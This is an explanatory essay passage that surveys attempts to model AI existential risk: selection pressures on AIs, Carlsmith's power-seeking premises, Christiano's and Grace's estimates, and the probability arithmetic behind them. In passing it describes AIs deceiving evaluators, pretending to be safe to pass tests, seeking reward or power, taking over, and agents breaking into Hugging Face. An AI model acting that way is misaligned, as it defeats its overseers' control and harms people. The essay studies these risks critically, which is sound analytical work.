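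They are less convincing on deception. An AI that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish, they argue, so the explanation is circular. For the deception to be truly Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But an AI can mislead its evaluators without intending to. If people reward agreeable answers, flattery will spread whether or not any AI has a motive to hide, and so could more harmful habits that evaluators mistake for good work.

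Boudry returned to the subject in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a response to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that AIs able to evolve might become dangerous long before they match human intelligence. Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought such an ecosystem was further off than they suggested.

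### A market in which machines copy themselves

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes wrote the economic model that Cowen wanted, which none of the philosophers or biologists had done. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms use machines to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how the machine divides its output. The machine first makes a fixed number of copies of itself, including its software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. People control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine.

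Ideally each machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can produce three units in total, so it makes one copy and two units of goods. A small copying error then produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If firms cannot tell the two types apart, they give both the same electricity. Although no machine in this economy wants anything or deceives anyone, the faulty type then multiplies about elevenfold in 25 generations, while the correct type only replaces itself.

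If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of machines that copy themselves too much falls to zero, so a firm that owns one earns nothing from the extra copies and cuts the machine's electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy can then be *stable*, meaning that a few faulty machines will not outgrow the rest. They also prove that if buyers know nothing about the software, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

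Their main result covers the case in between, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine makes. According to Ely and Szentes, zero consumption is the only stable outcome even when the signal is very precise, as long as it isn't perfect. A machine with a tiny error has a tiny advantage, but its signals look almost normal, so buyers barely mark down its price. As the error gets smaller, this penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage, so the advantage always exceeds the penalty when the error is small enough.

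In October 2023, Cowen wrote about the paper in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* on Marginal Revolution. He left readers to judge the approach and conclusions for themselves, but said that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". This was the kind of public acknowledgement that the Manifold betting question had asked about, and it came in the month of the question's deadline, but it covered only "some" of the claims. He suggested several changes. The model has *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output, but he thought that rising costs would slow down machines that keep copying themselves. He added that faulty machines might grow at the expense of other machines rather than of people. He also repeated his request for a wider choice of contracts because, as he read the draft, the only thing people could do about a faulty machine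 was destroy it if they detected it.

In the January 2024 draft, people respond through prices and electricity rather than by destroying machines, but there are still no contracts. Contracts would not affect these machines, which have no preferences that a payment could satisfy. A bigger weakness is that people never change the rules. Electricity in the model is useful only for running machines, so its owners keep supplying it without payment, even to machines that produce nothing for them. Real owners would probably begin unplugging machines well before consumption reached zero. Ely and Szentes have shown that prices alone may not contain self-copying software, which is an interesting and unobvious result, but it falls well short of showing that people would let the software starve them.

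Brennan and colleagues focus on Cowen's first assumption. In their model, an AI can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct when the two conflict, and people copy the AIs that took the action they wanted. Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. A family of AIs that always completes the task dies out in the first generation in which people reward conduct, which is the fifth on average. The family that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its members complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each member earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

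This seems to support Cowen, but it depends on all the copies facing the same verdict at once. If each customer judged its own copy independently, always completing the task would be the best strategy. The result also depends on people being the judges. In a *sandbox*, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the AI finished its task, selection favours AIs that always finish it, whatever rule they break. Brennan and colleagues find that AIs can learn people's trade-offs from enough experience with people, and that more of this experience makes the learning harder to undo, but that later training in a sandbox still works against it. So AIs will evolve to please us only to the extent that we, and not an automatic scorer, decide which ones to keep.

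In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AIs' behaviour affects how fast the human population grows, and people's responses affect how fast AIs reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) covers a later stage, when AIs design their successors, and treats their evolution as a directed walk through an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Its AIs cannot change how they design their successors in response to what people do, so the model leaves out the bargaining that Cowen's second assumption is about.

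### Selection during training

Selection also happens within the training of a single AI. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), developers reward some of a model's outputs, and a habit that tends to accompany those outputs can become more common, much as a trait spreads through a population.

Hendrycks cited the *Price equation*, which describes such changes in general. Its simplest form assumes that offspring inherit a trait exactly. The change in the trait's average level then equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by average reproductive success. In the two-type model, suppose 10% of AIs are ruthless and their growth factor is 1.045. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.00405 and average success is 1.0045, so the ruthless share rises by about 0.4 percentage points, to 10.4%.

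The Price equation holds for any population by arithmetic, so citing it does not help to show that selfish AIs will spread. Showing that requires measuring whether selfishness and success go together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) begins with a simple simulated learner whose reward depends on the quality of its actions. Traits that happened to accompany high reward became more common, and those that accompanied low reward became rarer. The experiments then test whether the equation tracks the traits of small language models during training, a kind of measurement that Hendrycks's argument lacked in 2023.

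In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers note that qualitative arguments "currently dominate the discussion", which is close to what Cowen had told Hendrycks. They tested the framework on several training set-ups, and they predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn it a reward instead of simply doing the task. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it starts out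 very rare.

This work meets much of Cowen's demand for a mathematical model that others can check against data. It also includes a version of his first assumption, because developers choose what to reward. But he had asked about many separate people choosing which AIs to use and what contracts to offer them, while van der Weij and colleagues study what happens before a model reaches any customer. A model that seeks reward is also not necessarily dangerous, but it threatens people's control if it can get more reward by seizing power than by doing its work. Other economists have modelled that choice directly.

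## Arguments split into premises with a probability on each

Several people who answered Cowen in 2023 pointed him to arguments already split into numbered premises with a probability on each, a method called *premise decomposition*. The usual example was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, written two years before Cowen told Roberts that nobody had produced a single model.

The method multiplies the probabilities of the premises to get the probability that all of them are true. Every probability after the first has to be *conditional*, meaning that it assumes the earlier premises are true. Suppose a traveller has a 50% chance of catching an early train and, after catching it, a 90% chance of making the connection. The chance of arriving on time is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Multiplying 50% by the share of all travellers who make the connection, which is 45%, would give 22.5%. That would be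 wrong because the 45% already accounts for the travellers who missed the early train.

Cowen had asked to see the assumptions and talk about them, and a list of premises makes that easy. A reader who rejects one number can replace it and recalculate the overall probability. A forum post about Carlsmith's argument, *Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI*, calls it "a rough quantitative model" that may be useful even to people who would choose very different probabilities.

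An economist would probably still object that a list of premises doesn't show how the probabilities respond to a change in policy. In the bread market, we could work out a tax's effect on the price because the model described how buyers and bakers respond to prices. If a government doubled its spending on AI inspections, the reader would have to guess again at each probability, so comparative statics is limited to changing a number and multiplying.

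### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not humanity goes extinct.

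Carlsmith's argument is about what he called APS systems, which have three properties. *Advanced capability* means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that the models they plan with include a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do by gaining power over people.

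Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the six premises the short labels used here.

| Premise | Claim | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
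| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave Incentives less than 100% mainly because companies may not need such systems. Collections of narrow, specialized programs might do the same work.

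For Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever the circumstances. But the premise covers only the circumstances the system will actually meet, and he found the difficulty of that task much harder to think about. Developers can restrict those circumstances, monitor the system, and train it heavily against any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith thought a system might pass their tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and could fool people who were looking for deception.

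Carlsmith gave Power-Seeking 65% because, if safe systems are much harder to build, he expected less responsible developers to use unsafe ones and others to feel pressure to follow. Much of the remaining 35% reflects the chance of "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people time to respond. He gave Disempowerment only 40% because he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power.

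Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without new numbers for the separate premises. Fairly small changes to the original numbers would bring the product above 10%. It becomes 10.4% if Possibility and Power-Seeking rise from 65% to 75%, Incentives from 80% to 92%, and the two premises at 40% to 46%. Someone who considers Possibility and Incentives settled would get 9.9% from Carlsmith's other four numbers.

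He later condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press essay collection. Thorstad cites this version as a 2025 publication and takes the same six premises from it.

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and visions of the future that specific are generally wrong. In addition, the people he discussed it with most were his friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about AI. With a range that wide, the report supports taking the risk seriously much better than it supports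 the 5% figure.

### Whether misaligned AIs would seek that much power

Thorstad disputes Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, which he thinks both rely on instrumental convergence. Agents that would find power useful may not pursue it, and those that do may want only a modest amount. A catastrophe requires them to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems on power-seeking show that agents will pursue that much.

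Misalignment comes in degrees too. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad says that the well-known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal are mostly mild and come from very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects systems trained on a large part of human knowledge to make such mistakes less often. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

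The chatbot's answer is weak evidence because it shows only that a system can recognize the right answer to a question about ethics, and many people who can do that still behave badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 probably could have explained why breaking in was wrong. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that the step from some misalignment to catastrophic misalignment needs its own argument. A reader who agreed and cut Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 10% would get a total of 1.3%.

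Other researchers have begun to look for evidence on the separate steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, and adds one about whether an AI system knows it is in training. Cowen later asked for this kind of follow-up when he said worriers should develop a literature.

### Other versions of the argument

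In December 2022 the blogger Rohit Krishnan published *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, which he modelled on the Drake equation. The astrophysicist Frank Drake devised that equation in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying several factors. Krishnan estimated the chance of "scary AI" by multiplying the probabilities that an AI would be truly intelligent, have its own goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, have no rivals of its own kind, have an alien morality, improve itself, deceive people, and develop fast. Safety concerns had seemed silly to him at first, but he said that listing the nine factors made him "vastly more sympathetic" to them. His estimate was still much lower than Carlsmith's.

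A commenter recommended the equation under Cowen's "Model this!" post in April 2023. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reprints the comment, in which the commenter called the equation an interesting exercise but compared AI doom to a millennial cult. The equation was one of the first "models" anyone showed Cowen, and both its creator and the commenter were sceptics.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a request much like Cowen's, but for premises and a conclusion rather than mathematics. He asked whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in May 2023 with a post titled *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Bensinger (2023) warned that people believe in AGI ruin because many separate pieces of evidence have shifted their probabilities, not because of a "crisp deductive argument". He wrote out a deductive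 version anyway, to help people say which premises they wanted to discuss.

Bensinger's argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. His five premises are roughly as follows:

1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
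2. They won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If these three things are true by default, and breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, human extinction is very likely.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The first three premises each hold only "as a strong default", and Bensinger put no number on any of the five. He foresaw the objection that three strong defaults together may not make extinction very likely. One of his answers was that he could define "strong default" as strong enough to make the fourth premise true, but the first three premises then become harder to establish. If "very likely" means 90%, and the conclusion needs four claims, each equally probable given the ones before it, then each has to be about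 97% likely.

Another version, the argument from "competent malign agents", comes from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* assumes that people will build superhuman AI and take no special action to make it safe. It then argues that at least some of these systems will probably have goals, that the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction, and that the future will very likely be bad if most of them have bad goals. AI Impacts rates the argument "suggestive but not watertight". One objection it lists is that the argument also seems to apply to corporations, so proponents need to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk.

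Grace put numbers on this argument in her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* She thought that a world with some smart AIs with bad goals might still defeat them, so she estimated how much of the world's future "cognitive labour", or useful thinking, would go towards bad futures. She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents, and that agents would control half of their own thinking and 20% of other systems' thinking. Agents would then control about 28% of all cognitive labour (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2). If half of their goals are bad, about 14% of the total would go towards bad futures.

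That 14% is an average share of labour, not the probability that bad goals would get more labour than good ones. That might never happen if bad goals got exactly 14% in every possible future, but it would happen about 14% of the time if they got all the labour in one future out of seven and none in the others. Grace therefore built a second version with a distribution for each guess. In 27% of its futures, bad goals got more labour than good ones. This can be higher than 14% because people spend their own labour on many things, and only part of it goes towards a good future. She then lowered the figure to 18%, since AIs with different bad goals would interfere with each other and people might still own the money that AIs earn. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%.

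Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published his own breakdown in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, including 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war. He gave a further 15% to humanity ruining its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. These add up to a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

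### Where the numbers differ

| Version | Outcome | How the parts combine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Multiply six premises | 5%, later above 10% |
| Krishnan | "Scary AI" | Multiply nine factors | Much lower than Carlsmith's |
| Grace | AIs with bad goals control the future | Compare shares of cognitive labour, then adjust | 18% |
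| Christiano | Humanity ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI | Add three separate outcomes | 46%, including 22% for takeover |
| Bensinger | Early STEM-level AGI kills everyone | Deduce from five premises | "Very likely" |

Carlsmith's total of 5% and Christiano's 46% are closer than they look, because they are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's accounts for a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070, whereas Christiano's assumes that somebody builds them. Christiano's also covers disasters in which no AI seizes power.

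Carlsmith and Christiano estimated what will happen given that people will try to prevent a catastrophe, while AI Impacts described what would happen if they didn't. In the discussion of his numbers, Christiano said that his 15% probability of a takeover by human-built systems would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid one.

The four versions about takeover still share the same core premises: somebody builds very capable AI, the AI pursues goals, the goals conflict with what people want, and people fail to stop it. The writers disagree most about whether the goals would conflict. Bensinger thought it practically impossible to give one of the first STEM-level systems all of our core values, and very difficult to give it even enough of them to make it safe. He cited Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex and fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin the result. Grace found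 this unconvincing. AI systems had learned to generate realistic human faces without anyone writing down that a face has a nose, and she thought they might learn human values more accurately than she could describe them. But she acknowledged that a system may learn what people value and still pursue something else.

They also disagreed about what happens when there are many AIs. Krishnan treated a lack of rivals as a condition for danger, because competition between humans has kept any one of them from dominating. Bensinger didn't expect competition to help, because if none of the AIs value human survival, they have no reason to stop one of them from killing everyone and some reason to help it. Krishnan's equation gives this possibility a probability of zero, because it multiplies by the probability that an AI has no rivals, which is zero in this case.

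Krishnan's total is lower partly because he required conditions that Carlsmith did not. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on rapid self-improvement or on one AI system dominating the world. Assigning a 50% probability to each of three extra conditions (no rivals, self-improvement and fast development) divides the total by eight. A comparison of the two estimates should therefore start with whether a catastrophe needs those conditions.

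### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky used the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for one way that splitting an argument into premises can produce probabilities that are too low. A writer lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50% and put Trump's chances at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that an estimate was unreasonable, but a candidate who had survived the first few stages was clearly stronger than Silver had thought, and should have had a better than even chance at each remaining stage.

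People can also choose how many premises to split an argument into. AI Impacts used three, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* uses five claims for much the same argument. Suppose a writer divides Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise into three steps: the AIs survive the response to a trillion-dollar disaster, they then gain more power than all the people opposing them, and people never win it back. The three conditional probabilities should still multiply to 40%. But few people would check that, and if the writer says "probably" for each step, the total varies widely depending on what number they have in mind.

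| Probability on each of the three steps | Disempowerment | Carlsmith's total |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 40% | 5.1% |
| 74% | 41% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 34% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% |

Someone who thinks each of these steps is a little more likely than not will therefore cut Carlsmith's estimate almost in half without learning anything new. This problem is larger with Krishnan's nine factors. If each has a 70% chance, their product is only 4%, and each must be about 93% likely for the product to reach 50%.

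Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into more premises can make the final probability too low, and he restated his six-premise argument with three. He gave 65% to people being able to build APS systems, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing a catastrophe. This gives 4.6%, slightly less than the original version. If the extra premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. This is a weak test, though, because he had tried to make his answers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to ask one group of people for six numbers and another group for three.

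A related mistake is to treat premises as more independent than they are. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is an 80% chance that developers deploy misaligned systems, an 80% chance that those systems cause serious damage, and an 80% chance that people then fail to regain control. If it is easy, each of these chances is 10%. A forecaster who considers each step separately will give each one 45%, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But the chance of all three happening is (0.8³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 26%.

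The forecaster went wrong by ignoring what the earlier steps would reveal. If developers have deployed misaligned systems, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of serious damage rises to 72%. If that damage also occurs, the chance of failing to regain control is 79%. Multiplying 45%, 72% and 79% gives 26% again. Carlsmith made one such adjustment, saying that the chance of trillion-dollar failures "goes up a lot" if safe systems are much harder to build. He worried that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

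Krishnan was less worried. He assumed his factors were independent, but also said people would naturally adjust each one while keeping the others in mind. People who do this are using conditional probabilities, which they can multiply without assuming independence. Otherwise, the product will be too low if the factors tend to occur together. He thought merging the factors was worse, because a word like "intelligence" would then have to cover everything from solving problems to escaping human control.

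Carlsmith made a similar defence. An argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on, and some events really do require many conditions. Showing that one method is biased doesn't show that the alternatives are better. Grace said that her own calculation probably committed the multiple-stage fallacy and guessed that this was fine. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the fallacy is a good reason to distrust very low overall probabilities calculated from long lists of premises.

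### Several routes to the same outcome

Even if every conditional probability is correct, their product is only the chance of reaching catastrophe by one route. Carlsmith pointed out that his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway.

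The argument about AI agents with bad goals is the first of ten in Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). If there were five independent routes to a catastrophe and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the routes may overlap. If all five depended on the same failure of oversight and happened together or not at all, the chance would still be 5%. Christiano avoided this problem by choosing outcomes that exclude one another, so he could add their probabilities.

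Adding routes can inflate an estimate, just as multiplying steps can shrink one. A writer who is reluctant to give any scenario less than 1% can reach 20% by thinking of twenty scenarios. The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the writer treats as needing explanation. An optimist can use Krishnan's list, but a pessimist can just as easily argue that survival requires researchers to solve alignment, every leading developer to use the solution, governments to prevent misuse, and the resulting society to remain stable. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving and a 59% chance of catastrophe.

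Zvi Mowshowitz distrusted short lists of steps. In May 2023 he wrote four essays for an Open Philanthropy contest, which asked, among other things, how likely a catastrophe from loss of control would be if somebody developed AGI by 2070. *Stages of Survival* follows the paths through AGI development on which people might keep or lose control. *Types and Degrees of Alignment* distinguishes several meanings of "aligned", since an AI that obeys its owner may still be dangerous to everyone else. *The Crux List* collects many questions whose answers could change a person's estimate, and Mowshowitz called even that list highly incomplete.

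In the fourth essay, *To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens*, Mowshowitz addressed readers who accepted much of the argument for AI risk but still thought catastrophe fairly unlikely. He wanted them to imagine a world with many AI systems more capable than people, and to work out what those systems and their owners would do next. Otherwise they could easily demand a detailed story of how everyone dies, find a doubtful step in it, and assume that things go well if that step fails.

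This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Carlsmith's 5% as the whole risk, though Carlsmith himself didn't. But Mowshowitz gives no rule for combining the answers to so many questions, so two readers could agree on every answer and still arrive at very different probabilities. His advice to trace what each system and each owner would do is closer to how economists build a model, but economists would also write down what each system and owner wants and solve for the result.

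## Probability models with uncertain inputs

Carlsmith put a single number on each of his six premises, although he was unsure of most of them. One way to reflect that doubt in the overall probability is to replace each number with a *probability distribution*, which assigns a plausibility to each possible value. Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty might become a curve that peaks at 40% and tapers off towards 5% and 85%. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws one value from each of the six curves, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the range of overall probabilities and how often each one comes up.

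A modeller can also arrange the steps in a network, where each quantity is a node and an arrow shows that one quantity affects another. A cause that affects several steps, such as the difficulty of alignment, gets its own node. The computer can first sample a value for that difficulty, then sample the later steps from probability distributions that depend on it.

### The Analytica model

Three months after Cowen's EconTalk interview, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) presented a network based on Carlsmith's premises in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They built it in Analytica, a program for drawing and running such models, and put it online so that readers could enter their own numbers. They hoped it would help people who disagree about AI talk to each other. Their precedent was a decades-long dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model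 focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations involved then agreed on a plan.

The network has roughly 150 objects in three main parts. The first part multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, using his estimates, the reader's own, or those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. The second part covers the "outside view", meaning evidence from comparable cases, such as how reliable past predictions of extinction and of transformative technology have been. Readers rate how strongly this evidence suggests a catastrophe. The third part combines the first two using weights the reader chooses. A weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's argument count three times as much as the outside view.

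The reviewers disagreed widely, and their median total was 9.15%. To represent disagreement on a premise, the model converts each reviewer's probability p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to the results. Converting back gives a distribution that stays between 0% and 100%. Sampling all six distributions gives a total below 1% about half the time and above 15% about a tenth of the time.

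Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so the model allows for one event making the next more likely. But it treats the errors in those probabilities as unrelated, so it may combine a very pessimistic value for Alignment Difficulty with a very optimistic one for Disempowerment. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are probably related.

Readers can test the effect of uncertainty by starting with Carlsmith's six estimates and widening the distributions around them together. With no uncertainty, the total risk is 5%. As the distributions widen, the median falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. Martin and colleagues consider it an illusion that greater uncertainty makes the world safer, but another writer had already used the same effect to argue that the risk is much lower than most people in the field think.

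### How Bates reached 1.6%

Alex Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents AGI. Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people from online forums that often discuss AI risk for the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

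Bates then had a computer make 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer to the first step at random, then an answer to the second step, possibly from someone else, and so on. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%. Bates's preferred average of all 5,000 was 1.6%.

Many of the forecasts are low because they multiply the probabilities of several steps, so a high estimate for one step cannot offset a low estimate for another. Four steps at 60% each give a probability of about 13%. Adding a fifth step at 10% lowers it to 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% leaves it unchanged.

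For a smaller example of the effect, suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. This gives 27 equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 10% | Combinations | Products (number of combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 72.9% (1), 40.5% (3), 22.5% (3), 12.5% (1) |
| One | 12 | 8.1% (3), 4.5% (6), 2.5% (3) |
| Two | 6 | 0.9% (3), 0.5% (3) |
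| Three | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of the 27 products is 12.5%, the same as the product of three 50% probabilities. The median is only 4.5%. The eight combinations without a low value account for about four fifths of the mean, so a few very dangerous cases raise the mean while most cases are fairly safe.

When a risk is uncertain, the estimated probability of catastrophe depends on how its possible values are averaged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a risk is 1% or 49%. The bad outcome will then happen 25% of the time, which is the mean. Bates used the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts the probabilities to odds, averages them by multiplying and taking a root, and converts back. It gives 9% here, and anyone who offered bets on the bad outcome at those odds would lose money on average.

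Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations despite the many places they could seemingly arise. If a coin toss decides whether our galaxy contains a million civilizations or none but ours, the mean is half a million, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The mean is misleading here because the question is how likely we are to be alone. Martin and colleagues point out, however, that the mean is the relevant quantity when the question is how probable a catastrophe is.

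The mean of Bates's synthetic forecasts was about 9.7%, so the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% combines two changes. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and multiplying the results, which gives extra weight to people who were nearly certain that a step would happen. Multiplying the ordinary means for each step instead gives about 9.7%, without any simulation. The rest of the drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from the choice of average for the synthetic forecasts.

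Bates replied to critics that geometric means are a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts, and that the distribution matters more than any average. For example, if one electrician did dangerous work in an area, the risk of a house fire there might average 10% a year, but each house has a risk of either 1% or 50%. A buyer would do well to find out which before deciding what to do. Studying what makes AI more or less dangerous is worthwhile for the same reason. But a survey of single numbers can't show how likely each kind of world is. The data can't distinguish a respondent who answers 50% because the outcome seems like a coin toss from one who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible.

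The 1.6% figure was also sensitive to a few low answers. When Bates removed the most extreme ones at a reader's suggestion, the figure rose to about 7%. Almost everyone in the survey had put the overall risk above 1.6%.

### Whether the inputs are independent

Mixing different people's answers assumes that someone's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs and gave the example of the first AGI being a simulated human brain, which would affect both when it arrives and how easy it is to align.

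In the three-step example, if the three probabilities always move together, the steps are all at 10%, all at 50% or all at 90%. The products are then 0.1%, 12.5% and 72.9%, which raises the median from 4.5% to 12.5% and the mean from 12.5% to 28.5%. So even someone who correctly uses the mean will get the wrong answer if they ignore the correlation.

The same error is smaller in Bates's own data. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together gives a mean of about 17%, against 9.7% for the synthetic forecasts, which mix answers from different people. The geometric mean of odds rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates thought an error of that size tolerable for such a rough estimate, but assuming independence removed almost half of the mean risk, and the mean is the measure that suits a bet.

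Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause, which we can't determine from six numbers per person. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* suggests that people first settle on how gloomy they are about a subject and then answer every specific question to match. If so, the correlation comes from a reasoning habit, and mixing the answers may usefully remove it. But if the answers move together because a hard alignment problem would make several steps more likely, mixing them discards information.

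The same problem can make a system of safeguards look stronger than it is. *What are the odds?* (2025) describes a model where a catastrophe must get through four layers of safety, and notes that if some layers depend on others, there may effectively be only two. If each layer fails 10% of the time, four independent layers all fail once in 10,000 cases, while two both fail once in 100.

A simulation also does not remove the bias that comes from choosing which outcome to explain. If survival needs three independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, the median risk is 95.5%. Fixing each probability at 50% gives a risk of 87.5%, so adding uncertainty makes the world look more dangerous.

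### Whether the Analytica model answered Cowen

A reader of the Analytica post thought the model might be enough to resolve the Manifold question about Cowen as "yes". A second commenter agreed that it was plausibly a model of how the world is supposed to end, because it has a series of causal steps, each conditional on the one before. The commenter thought it fair to use technical models for technical questions and expert judgement for political ones. Nobody has a mathematical model of how likely the United States and China are to fight over Taiwan, so analysts run war games and ask experts. COVID modelling also combined equations for the spread of infection with looser judgements about how the public would respond.

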